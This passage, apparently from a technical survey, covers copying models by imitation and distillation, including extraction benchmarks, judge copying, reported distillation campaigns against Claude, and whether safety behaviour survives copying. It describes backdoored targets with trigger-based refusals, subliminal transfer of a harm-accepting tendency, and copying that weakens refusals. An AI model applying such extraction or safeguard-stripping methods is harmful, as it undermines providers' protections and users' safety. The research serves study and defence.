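| Libero-10, a set of 10 tasks | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Hanging up a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

Older information can help because the surrogate's errors have had less time to affect it. It also helps the surrogate copy human habits, such as one operator's pause before pulling open a drawer, because a single current image doesn't show how long the pause has lasted. Chunking was clearly better at hanging up the tool, which the researchers attribute to combining predictions made from several moments.

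They also proved that basing actions on observations up to $k$ steps old can reduce the worst-case growth from $2^H$ to about $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For $H=100$ and $k=10$, the growth falls from about $10^{30}$ to about $3\times10^{10}$, which is still far too large for a useful guarantee. The success rates are better evidence that the remedies work, although they measure whether the robot finished its task, not how closely it followed the operator.

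### On-policy distillation

A language model also acts in sequence, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. A student trained on a fixed set of the teacher's texts learns to continue the teacher's writing, but when used it has to continue its own writing. *On-policy distillation* applies DAgger's idea to this problem by having the student write an answer and the teacher score each token.

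For a prompt $x$ and a student's answer $y_1,\dots,y_H$, the score of token $y_t$ is

$$r_t=\log p_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. If the student gave its token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the teacher gives it 80%, the score is about 0.5 and the token becomes more likely. The student then writes new answers and the process repeats.

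In DAgger the target supplies the action it would have taken, whereas here the teacher only needs to score what the student wrote. Some versions get more information from each position by scoring several tokens to which the student gave high probability. *SWE-OPD* (2026) does this for programming agents, whose histories of code and tool outputs can exceed 128,000 tokens. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) distinguishes between methods that treat each token separately and methods that reward the whole answer. Treating tokens separately ignores how a choice affects the text that follows, so the student isn't penalized for a plausible token that makes the rest of the answer harder to get right.

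The method requires the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote. A company distilling its own model has them, but an outsider may receive only text. The method is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens, although *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends it to models from different families.

On-policy distillation covers the states that the student reaches from the chosen prompts, but gives no information about other prompts. It can also miss rare answers. The average score is the negative of the *reverse KL divergence*, a measure of the difference between student and teacher. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes how this measure encourages the student to concentrate on the teacher's most common responses. Suppose the teacher answers a prompt with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. A student that always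 answers A has a divergence of only 0.105, where zero is a perfect match. The teacher never scores B because the student never writes it.

### When the teacher's feedback helps

Reported gains from on-policy distillation vary. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training language models, reports that the method can shorten a student's answers by more than half without a reliable change in accuracy. Other researchers have found that it produces more accurate students than training on the teacher's texts does, which is puzzling if plain copying with log loss is enough. Several papers from 2026 offer explanations.

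The student may be too limited to represent the teacher. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, first removed this obstacle by training each teacher from the student's own base model. On arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, students trained on the teacher's texts matched its accuracy. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the texts and the teacher scores them, was neither more accurate nor faster. When the teacher was a much stronger model, students trained on its texts fell well short of its accuracy. A strong teacher may rarely write solutions that a small student can learn, so a fixed set of its texts contains few of them. The teacher can still score such a solution highly if the student writes it.

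Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for agents in simple control tasks in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*. Their method queries the target for actions along the surrogate's path and learns which actions lead to good results, without having to reproduce every choice the target makes. It beat behavior cloning and DAgger, with the largest gains when the surrogate's network was much smaller than the target's. They proved that no method using only recordings can match its guarantee without stronger assumptions.

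Mistakes by the teacher are another explanation. Sriraman and colleagues consider a teacher that takes a random action with probability $\eta$ at each of $H$ steps, and a student that should perform as well as the teacher would without those errors. The chance that a recorded run contains no errors is about $(1-\eta)^H$, or about one in 1,000 when $\eta=0.2$ and $H=31$. They proved that training on recordings needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with $H$, whereas a version of on-policy distillation needs a number that grows only with $H^2$ if the copier knows how the errors arise. In their tests, which included adding 31 numbers modulo 7, this version clearly outperformed training on recordings when the teacher made many errors, and was about as good when it made few.

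These gains are in performance, not fidelity, and in this last case the student improves by not reproducing its teacher's errors.

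## Copying language models through their text

Services that sell access to a language model usually return only text. A tester can compare two models' labels or steering decisions by counting how often they match. This doesn't work for paragraphs, because two models can word the same advice differently, and a small change in wording can reverse the advice.

The inputs are also practically unlimited. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but the meaningful ones far outnumber any set of queries.

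Most services also pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can return different replies. If the target answers a prompt with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, two of its own replies match only 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$), and a copy with exactly the same probabilities would match it equally often. A copy that always answered A would match 70% of the time, although it is less faithful. A tester can avoid this problem by making both models choose their most likely tokens, or by comparing how often each answer appears over many replies. Rare replies are also hard to observe. If the target refuses a request once in 100 tries, the copier has to send the same prompt about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal.

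The copier usually starts from a model already trained on a large amount of text, and often also trained to follow instructions. This starting model can answer most prompts before it sees any of the target's replies. On a prompt unlike any of the queries, the copy will mostly answer as the starting model would have. If the starting model and the target learned from similar text, the copy may agree with the target there anyway, so agreement alone doesn't show that the copying worked.

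### How testers compare replies

One approach is to measure how similar the texts are. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts how many short word sequences in one text also appear in the other. BERTScore can recognise different words with similar meanings. It uses a language model to turn each token into a list of numbers and compares the lists by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For a reply $y$ from the target and a reply $\hat y$ from the copy, it computes

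$$P=\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{\hat t\in\hat y}\max_{t\in y}\cos(\hat t,t),\qquad R=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t\in y}\max_{\hat t\in\hat y}\cos(\hat t,t),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$P$ is high if everything in the copy's reply has a counterpart in the target's, and $R$ is high if the reverse holds. Testers often rescale $F$ so that unrelated sentences score about 0 and identical ones score 1. Neither measure is good at detecting a small change that reverses the meaning, such as the one-word difference between "This dose is safe for a child" and "This dose is unsafe for a child". A correct answer in a different style can also score poorly.

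When problems have a definite result, a tester can compare the final answers and ignore the rest of the text. This removes the effect of style, but also hides how each model reached its answer. Two models that both answer 12 may have used different methods that give different results on another problem.

A tester can also give both models the same multiple-choice questions and count matching choices, which measures fidelity exactly as it is defined for classifiers. But the tester chooses the options, and in ordinary use a model's response might be an answer that isn't on the list, a request for more information or a refusal.

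### From copied style to copied reasoning

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. Human raters considered the copies competitive with ChatGPT, but on tests of knowledge and skill the copies closed little or none of the gap between the starting model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the queries represented well. The raters' impression was misleading because the copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which raters notice quickly, without much of its knowledge.

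Later attempts to copy reasoning worked much better. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 replies from its R1 model, roughly three quarters of which contained worked reasoning. A copy with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same starting model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, the kind of training that had produced R1's reasoning.

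These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Worked steps reveal much more about a method than a bare answer does, the competition problems resembled many of the queries, and the starting model was far stronger than those of 2023. But the figures measure accuracy, not how often the copy agrees with R1. With accuracies of 72.6% and 79.8%, the copy and R1 could give the same final answer anywhere from 52% to 93% of the time.

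### Better answers without the same reasoning

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, measured both performance and fidelity. They copied models with up to 14 billion parameters into smaller ones from the same families and tested the copies on 19 sets of tasks. One of their three methods trained only on the target's text, while the other two also used its token probabilities.

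Copying helped the smallest models most. Compared with ordinary training on reference answers, it raised mathematics performance by 10.4% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.2% for one with 7 billion. The text-only method helped with mathematics and commonsense questions but did not significantly improve instruction following.

Ramesh and colleagues measured fidelity in mathematics by comparing the copies' final answers with the target's and using BLEU, a measure of text overlap, to compare their reasoning. The smaller copies often reached the same answers as the largest target, with agreement as high as 94.5% on one set of simple word problems. Copying also made their reasoning more like the target's than ordinary training did. But copies with more similar reasoning didn't perform better. Across six mathematics tests, the rank correlation between BLEU and performance was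 between −0.25 and 0.01, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and none of the values was statistically significant.

The paper also reports that agreement on final answers was unrelated to performance, or fell as performance rose. But if a target is right on 97% of problems, a copy's accuracy and its agreement with the target can differ by at most three percentage points, so the two should rise together. The negative correlations make more sense if "performance" means the improvement from copying, which is how the paper's text describes two similar calculations. A weak model can improve a lot and still agree with the target less often than a strong model that barely improved.

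The copies seem to have learned from the target despite the low similarity in reasoning. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the target's scores before copying, the accuracy of one small copy fell from 55.9% to 5.9%. But a low BLEU score could mean either that a copy used a different method or that it used the same method in different words. The copies' matching answers are therefore weak evidence that they would make the same mistakes as the target on harder problems.

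### Six methods under the same conditions

The benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* compares six ways of copying Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, into Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion. Each method used 1,000 queries and only the text of the target's replies. The researchers averaged accuracy over six standard tests of subjects such as science, general knowledge and arithmetic. They measured fidelity with rescaled BERTScore on 3,000 separate prompts. The last column shows how much of each reply was repeated four-token sequences.

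| Method | What the copy learns from | Accuracy | Text similarity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | The target's replies, preferred over the copy's own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 12.2% |
| SeqKD | The target's replies | 61.10% | 0.337 | 12.4% |
| Model Leeching | Only the answer extracted from each reply | 61.05% | 0.073 | 5.5% |
| QEDKS | Replies to generated questions and follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 | 11.9% |
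| LoRD | The target's replies and the copy's own attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 | 18.8% |
| GAD | Feedback from a network that tells the two models' replies apart | 55.80% | 0.148 | 56.3% |

QEDKS had the highest text similarity but came fourth in average accuracy. Model Leeching had by far the lowest similarity, because it discards everything in a reply except the answer, but it was almost as accurate as the best method. Accuracy also varied widely between subjects. GAD was the best method at arithmetic, with 86.1%, but the worst on a broad test of academic knowledge, with 35.1%. Model Leeching scored 63.4% on that test.

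More queries didn't make any of the four methods tested at several budgets noticeably more faithful.

| Method | Similarity, 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | Accuracy, 100 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 | 60.9% | 61.4% |
| SeqKD | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 60.7% | 60.5% |
| Model Leeching | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 | 61.7% | 56.3% |
| QEDKS | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 | 59.9% | 57.7% |

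The most likely reason is that the 8B model already resembled the target, since both are Llama models that Meta had trained to follow instructions. SeqKD went through its training examples once, in groups of 32, so 100 queries changed the surrogate's weights only three or four times. Its similarity of 0.343 must therefore come almost entirely from the starting model. The results don't include the 8B model before copying, so they can't show how much similarity the copying produced. At 10,000 queries, repeated sequences made up 46% of the SeqKD copy's replies and 41% of the SODA copy's, compared with 12% at 100 queries. This repetition probably explains much of their fall in similarity.

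Another part of the benchmark supports this reading. Its target was Qwen2.5-72B, and its surrogate was a 7B model from the same family that had not yet learned to follow instructions. With 1,000 queries, similarity was −0.019 for SeqKD, 0.043 for SODA and 0.142 for QEDKS. Because the target also changed, the starting model may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers also gave these copies and several other models 508 multiple-choice questions and counted how often each chose the same answer as the target.

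| Model | Trained on the target's replies in this experiment? | Same choice as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | No | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B, instruction-trained | No | 54.7% |
| QEDKS copy | Yes | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-trained | No | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the starting model | No | 27.8% |
| SODA copy | Yes | 25.4% |
| SeqKD copy | Yes | 25.2% |

Two instruction-trained models from the target's developer matched the target more often than any of the copies did. Two of the copies matched it slightly less often than their starting model. With a budget of 1,000 queries, the choice of starting model can therefore affect fidelity more than the copying method does.

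### Copying a judge

Some language models, called judges, grade the replies of other models. A judge can score one reply, choose the better of two or rank several. Its answers are short and come from a fixed list, so they are much easier to compare than essays. Judges are also valuable to copy because developers use their verdicts to train new models. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's model, grade replies for this purpose.

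Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeStealer*, tested whether a copier could ask a judge model only for scores and still predict which of two replies it would prefer and how it would rank several. They asked each judge to score replies from 1 to 10 and derived the other answers from those scores. If a judge gave two replies to the same question an 8 and a 5, they recorded the first as the winner, and they built rankings in the same way. They then trained the copy on the scores, winners and rankings.

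The table shows how often copies with 1.7 billion parameters agreed with four targets on questions from one public collection.

| Target | Same score | Within one point | Same choice of two | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.3% | 64.0% | 85.8% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 73.3% | 87.0% | 71.7% |

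The columns aren't directly comparable because the formats differ in difficulty. A random guess picks the right one of two replies about half the time, but puts three replies in the right order only about one time in six, ignoring ties. The copies were much better at predicting which reply the target would prefer than its exact scores. A copier would therefore get less reliable predictions of which replies would pass a threshold of 7 than of which reply the target would prefer.

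The method works across formats because the targets judged fairly consistently. On average, the winner implied by a target's scores matched its direct choice 88.7% of the time. This also limits the copy's accuracy, since even perfect score predictions wouldn't reveal the remaining choices. The 87.0% in the table is close to that limit. Sun and colleagues found that weaker judges were less consistent, so the method would probably work less well on them.

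The copy could also lose what it had learned earlier. When the researchers trained it on scores, then on comparisons and then on rankings, it matched 27.3% of GPT-5.4's exact scores on a second collection of questions. A final round of training on all three formats together raised this to 38.3%.

A copy of GPT-5.4 needed only about 300 queries to agree roughly with the original. It came within one point of GPT-5.4's score about half the time and chose the same one of two replies more than 70% of the time. The experiment shows that a copy can handle a format in which the target never answered. But the test questions came from the same collections as the queries, so the experiment doesn't test whether a copy would judge unfamiliar kinds of text as the target would.

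### What large copying campaigns asked for

Commercial copying campaigns focus on useful skills. In February 2026, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by the three Chinese companies it accuses of copying the model.

| Company | Exchanges | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, computer use and vision |
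| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading and politically sensitive questions |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to suggest versions of political questions that would pass censorship. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so the answers it recorded came from at least two models.

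NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint warning issued in September, names these three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that the six extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that Moonshot AI, for example, used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. A model trained on replies from several targets can't match all of them where they differ, and its developer may not want it to.

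The agencies also advise providers to subtly change the replies they send to suspected copiers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), providers can switch these users to a weaker model without telling them. The replies a copier collects may therefore not show how the target normally answers. Testing the copy on held-back queries wouldn't reveal the problem, because the target's replies to those queries would have the same defect.

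### Does safety behaviour carry over?

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as for help with weapons. A copying campaign that asks only about programming and mathematics records almost none of these refusals because it rarely sends the requests that trigger them. Anthropic considers copies made this way unlikely to keep the safeguards, but it doesn't report a test. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that tests of copies usually check skills but not safety characteristics.

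A copier who starts from a public model that already refuses harmful requests may weaken those refusals during copying, even if every query is harmless. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained small models on a public set of ordinary instructions. Half the training objective came from the set's reference answers and half from the token probabilities of a larger model in the same family. They varied whether the training text contained the markers that normally separate the turns of a conversation, and always included the markers in the safety tests. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests, on the test where copying with markers changed this rate most.

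| Starting model | Before training | Copied without markers | Copied with markers | Reference answers only, with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

For Gemma and Qwen, training on the reference answers alone did about as much damage as copying. So the target was probably not the main cause, and almost any further training might have had a similar effect. Llama lost more of its refusals through copying. Changes on some of the other safety tests were much smaller.

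When only the student's training text contained markers, Llama's compliance rate rose by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 27.6 points when the larger model's text contained them too. The combination seems to matter more than either format alone, although Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the format of the student's text. The experiment didn't compare targets with different refusal behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the copies refused the same requests as the larger models.

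*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tests more directly whether refusals pass from target to copy. The targets had a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that made them refuse almost every prompt containing a particular trigger. Copies trained on the targets' text inherited little of this behaviour, while those trained on the targets' token scores could inherit much more, depending partly on whether the training prompts exposed the trigger. The backdoor resembles the island in the unit square, because ordinary replies contain little information about a rule that applies only to rare prompts. Token scores contain more because they also cover words the target could have written but didn't.

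The strongest evidence for transfer concerns a broader tendency, the willingness to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept such harm and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of Qwen3-32B had answered correctly at least once, and trained copies on correct answers. The copies started from different models, including IBM's Granite, which comes from an unrelated family.

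The researchers then tested the copies on workplace decisions in which reaching a goal carried a stated risk of hurting someone. The table shows how often each model avoided the harmful option.

| Model | Harm-accepting version | Harm-avoiding version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, Qwen3-32B | 24.9% | 56.3% | 31.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B copy | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B copy | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

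The copies reproduced most of the difference between their targets, although neither the queries nor the answers mentioned such decisions. This extends the evidence on subliminal learning from lists of numbers to ordinary questions, and to models from different families. On-policy distillation, which used no text from the target, produced a smaller but still significant difference of 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite.

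At about 2% of positions in the answers, the two versions of the target would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "hold". Leaving these positions out of the training reduced the difference from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions didn't reduce it noticeably. Someone reading the answers would be unlikely to spot the tendency.

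Copies of a Mistral model trained in the same two ways showed smaller differences, and there was almost no difference when Granite was the starting model. The figures are rates, so they don't show whether a copy and its target made the same choice in the same scenario.

Tang and Yen found no consistent transfer on two standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. This is weak evidence about whether refusals transfer, because the targets hardly differed on those tests. On one of them, the harm-accepting version of Qwen3-32B complied with 5.5% of harmful requests and the harm-avoiding version with 5.0%. A better test would use targets that differ mainly in what they refuse and copy them using only harmless queries.

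Together, the experiments suggest that a copy is more likely to pick up a general tendency that slightly affects many ordinary answers than a rule that applies only to rare prompts. A model's refusal to help with weapons could come from either, so Anthropic's prediction is plausible for copies of Claude but untested.

A copier can add safety training afterwards, but its effect depends on the method. In Tang and Yen's experiments, fine-tuning the copies on examples of safe replies made them avoid harm less often, while training them to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones made them avoid it more often. Even then, copies of the harm-accepting target avoided harm less often than copies of the unmodified target given the same safety training.

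## Searching for disagreements with further queries

A copier who can still query the target model can look for the surrogate's errors by sending new inputs to both models and comparing the answers. Random inputs give a bound on how often the models disagree. Inputs chosen to provoke a disagreement can reveal rarer errors, but a search that finds none gives no such bound.

### Random tests

As in the average-case bound, a surrogate that disagrees with the target on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from a distribution $D$ passes $n$ independent tests from $D$ with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $3/n$, this probability is at most $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, so a tester who sees no disagreement in $n$ tests can conclude with 95% confidence that $\varepsilon$ is below about $3/n$. After 3,000 tests with no disagreement, this bound is about 0.1%. For 99% confidence,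 the bound is about $4.6/n$.

A few disagreements raise the bound without making the test useless.

| Disagreements in 3,000 tests | Observed rate | Upper bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |

If the tests are drawn uniformly from the whole unit square, about 7.5 of the 3,000 land on the island on average, and the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9975^{3000}$, or about one in 1,800. If all the tests come from below the diagonal, none can land on the island, and a surrogate that gets the island wrong passes with the same 0.1% bound, which then holds only for inputs below the diagonal.

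The test inputs must be independent of the surrogate's training. Agreement on the training queries is weak evidence, because training adjusted the surrogate to match them. Reusing a test set causes a similar problem. Suppose a copier trains 100 surrogates, tests them all on the same 3,000 inputs and keeps one that makes no mistakes. Up to 100 bad surrogates had a chance to pass by luck, so the bound on the error rate rises from $3/n$, or 0.1%, to $\ln(100/0.05)/n$, or about 0.25%. A copier who adds the disagreements found in a test to the training data and retrains also needs a new test set, because the surrogate has now been trained on answers from the old one.

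### Testing rare inputs and correcting for a shift

Random tests contain few rare inputs. If 1% of loan applicants have an unusual combination of debts and income, 3,000 random tests include only about 30 of them. Even if the copy matches the original on all 30, the two could still disagree on up to about 10% of this group.

A tester can *stratify* the test by dividing the inputs into regions and choosing how many tests each one gets. With 1,500 clean tests in each group, the bound is 0.2% for unusual applicants and 0.2% for ordinary ones. The bound for the rare group is about 50 times tighter than before, and the bound for the common group is about twice as loose. If region $s$ supplies a share $w_s$ of users' inputs and the models disagree on a share $\varepsilon_s$ of that region, the overall rate is

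$$\varepsilon=\sum_s w_s\,\varepsilon_s.$$

For both bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to be slightly looser, at about 0.25%.

Weighting can also correct for a known distribution shift. Let $D$ be the distribution of the test inputs and $D'$ the distribution of users' inputs. Each disagreement counts in proportion to how much more common its input is among users:

$$\hat\varepsilon'=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{D'(x_i)}{D(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1\big[\hat f(x_i)\neq f(x_i)\big].$$

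Suppose the tests are uniform over the unit square, while users' inputs are uniform over a square of side 0.1 centred on the island. The weight is 100 inside the small square and 0 elsewhere. On average, 7.5 tests land on the island, so the average estimate is $7.5\times100/3000$, or 25%, which is the true rate. But only about 30 of the 3,000 tests fall inside the small square, so a single estimate would typically be off by about 9 percentage points.

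The method fails for inputs that the tests could never include. If all the tests come from below the diagonal and all the users' inputs from above it, every weight in the sum is zero, so the estimate is 0% however badly the surrogate performs. With photographs, nobody knows the exact distribution of the tests or of the users' inputs, so a tester can only weight by features such as the time of day. The correction then misses any shift in other features.

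### Committees

When errors are rare, most random tests return the expected answer. To choose more informative inputs, the copier can train a committee of surrogates on the same recorded answers, with different random seeds and architectures, and compare their labels on many unqueried inputs. Where two members give different labels, at least one must disagree with the target, so querying that input always exposes an error.

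Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, proposed choosing inputs on which half the committee answers "yes" and half "no". If a share $p$ of the consistent set would answer "yes", the target's answer provides on average

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about which model is the target. That is one bit for an even split, 0.47 bits for a split of nine to one, and nothing if every model agrees. The committee serves as a random sample of the consistent set.

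For a classifier with a straight boundary, the error is calculated to fall in inverse proportion to the number of random queries, but exponentially with the number of queries chosen because a committee of models disagrees on them. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, proved that a committee of two achieves the exponential rate if the information gained per query stays above a positive minimum. Finding each query takes longer as the members improve, because they disagree less often. If they disagree on one input in 1,000, the copier has to screen about 1,000 inputs to find one, but screening doesn't use queries to the target.

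*Army of Thieves* (2023) applies the idea to copying image classifiers. It uses a committee of networks with different architectures, all started from public ImageNet models, and queries the target on the images they label most differently.

### What a committee misses

A committee can't reveal an error that all its members share. If the training queries missed the island, all ten surrogates will probably learn the diagonal rule, with slightly different lines. They will then disagree only in a thin strip along the diagonal, so the committee will select every query from that strip. It could select 3,000 queries without finding the island, whereas 3,000 random queries would hit it seven or eight times.

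Seung and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the target is among the models consistent with the answers so far, and that the committee members are drawn at random from those models, so some members could have islands. Trained networks are not random draws, because they share an inductive bias towards simple functions. Using different seeds or architectures removes only part of that bias.

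*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses the problem for committees of models that grade answers with numerical scores. Suppose there are $J$ members, each with an average error of zero and an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The members' average squared distance from the committee's mean score is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

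The expected squared error of the mean score is $\sigma^2$ minus this amount. The table shows both for ten members with $\sigma^2=1$.

| Correlation between errors | Disagreement | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The committee that disagrees least has the largest error. A copier can't detect this from the members' scores without an outside reference or further assumptions. Querying the target provides such a reference, but the copier has to use some queries on inputs where the committee agrees. For example, if the copy matches the target on 300 randomly chosen inputs of this kind, its error rate on them is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence.

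Another remedy is to train the members to disagree. *Agree to Disagree* makes every member fit the same training data and rewards them for giving different answers on a separate set of unfamiliar inputs. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) builds on this method but doesn't need the separate set. In the unit square, a member trained this way might answer "no" at (0.22, 0.72), but it could just as well answer "no" in any other gap between queries. The committee now covers more of the disagreement region, but the copier has many more places to check and little reason to check the island first.

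### Does disagreement predict errors after a shift?

Researchers have tested this mostly with models that predict real outcomes, so the errors below are measured against the truth rather than against a target model. Some results show strong prediction, and others show none.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) studied networks that predict how a simulated robot will move after a series of actions. When the actions resembled those of a robot doing its task, five copies of one network, trained with different seeds, disagreed more where their predictions were worse, with a rank correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and error. With random actions, the correlation fell to 0.027, so disagreement gave almost no information about which predictions were worse.

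Two other network designs did better on a test that varied both the starting situation and the actions, with correlations of 0.776 and 0.417. Vakalis also added a penalty for distance from the training data, which improved the ranking for the first design but slightly worsened it for the other two. A copier who relies on disagreement therefore needs to check it against the target on the kind of input that matters.

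A committee can often be wrong even when its members all agree. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) tested three classifiers on recordings of machine bearings under operating conditions left out of the training data. All three agreed on 28% of the 5,859 recordings, and 28.7% of those unanimous answers were wrong. The error rate was 72.9% where only two agreed, so unanimity was still a useful sign of a better answer. These results come from one small dataset with a severe shift in operating conditions.

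*Wrong Together* (2026) provides evidence that shared errors are part of the reason. It used six language models to simulate people's answers and tested whether disagreement between the models could distinguish valid estimates from invalid ones. The AUC, which is the chance that an invalid estimate shows more disagreement than a valid one (0.5 means guessing), was 0.87 for differences between two estimates and 0.16 lower for single estimates. An error that affects all six models equally cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from another, but it stays in a single estimate without causing disagreement.

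Agreement can also help rank whole models by their accuracy after a shift. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this ranking with the true one on 29 datasets and found a rank correlation above 0.7 on 20 of them. The correlation was 0.99 for CIFAR-10 images that had been artificially blurred or otherwise damaged. For Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from different hospitals, it was −0.64, so the ranking tended to put the worse models first. Good results on artificially damaged images are therefore weak evidence that agreement will be informative after a natural shift.

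### Directed search

A tester can also change an input step by step to widen the gap between the two models. This is a form of *differential testing*, which looks for inputs that make two similar programs behave differently. If $s$ and $\hat s$ are the target's and the surrogate's scores for a label, one step is

$$x\ \leftarrow\ x+\eta\,\nabla_x\,\big|\hat s(x)-s(x)\big|,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient gives the direction in which the gap grows fastest.

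Suppose the surrogate's score is 0.3 throughout the area around the island. The target's score is also 0.3 far from the island, but it starts to fall at a distance of 0.15 from the edge and reaches zero at the edge. At (0.30, 0.72), which is 0.05 from the edge, the gap between the two scores is 0.2. The gap rises to 0.22 at (0.29, 0.72) and falls to 0.18 at (0.31, 0.72), so the search moves left. It reaches the island in six steps of 0.01. Each step takes three queries to measure the slope in both directions, for a total of 18 queries.

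The search works only from starting points within 0.15 of the island, but these cover about 10% of the square, while the island itself covers 0.25%. If the target returned only labels, the search would have no slope to follow, and the tester could find the island only by chance.

Early tools had more access to the models than a copier usually has. DeepXplore used gradients from inside the models to find inputs that caused errors, as *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) describes. DeepXplore also tried to activate as many neurons as possible, on the theory that unused neurons might hide untested behavior. DiffChaser, published in 2019, needed only the models' outputs. It made random changes to inputs and kept the changes that brought a model closer to switching its label.

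Without gradients from the target, a tester needs many queries to measure the slope. Checking each number in an ImageNet picture separately would take over 150,000 queries per step. The tester can instead try random directions, as the generator in data-free copying does, or search a smaller space.

To find pictures on which two classifiers disagree, *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) searches the codes from which an image generator makes pictures. It starts with a set of codes, keeps those whose pictures produce the largest differences between the classifiers, and combines and alters them to make the next set. It also favors pictures unlike those already found, so that the search doesn't keep returning to the same disagreement. On eight pairs of classifiers with similar accuracy, it found on average four times as many disagreements as DRFuzz, an earlier tool that alters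 existing pictures. Both tools had the same testing budget, but it was based on running time, so the result doesn't directly show how many queries a copier would save.

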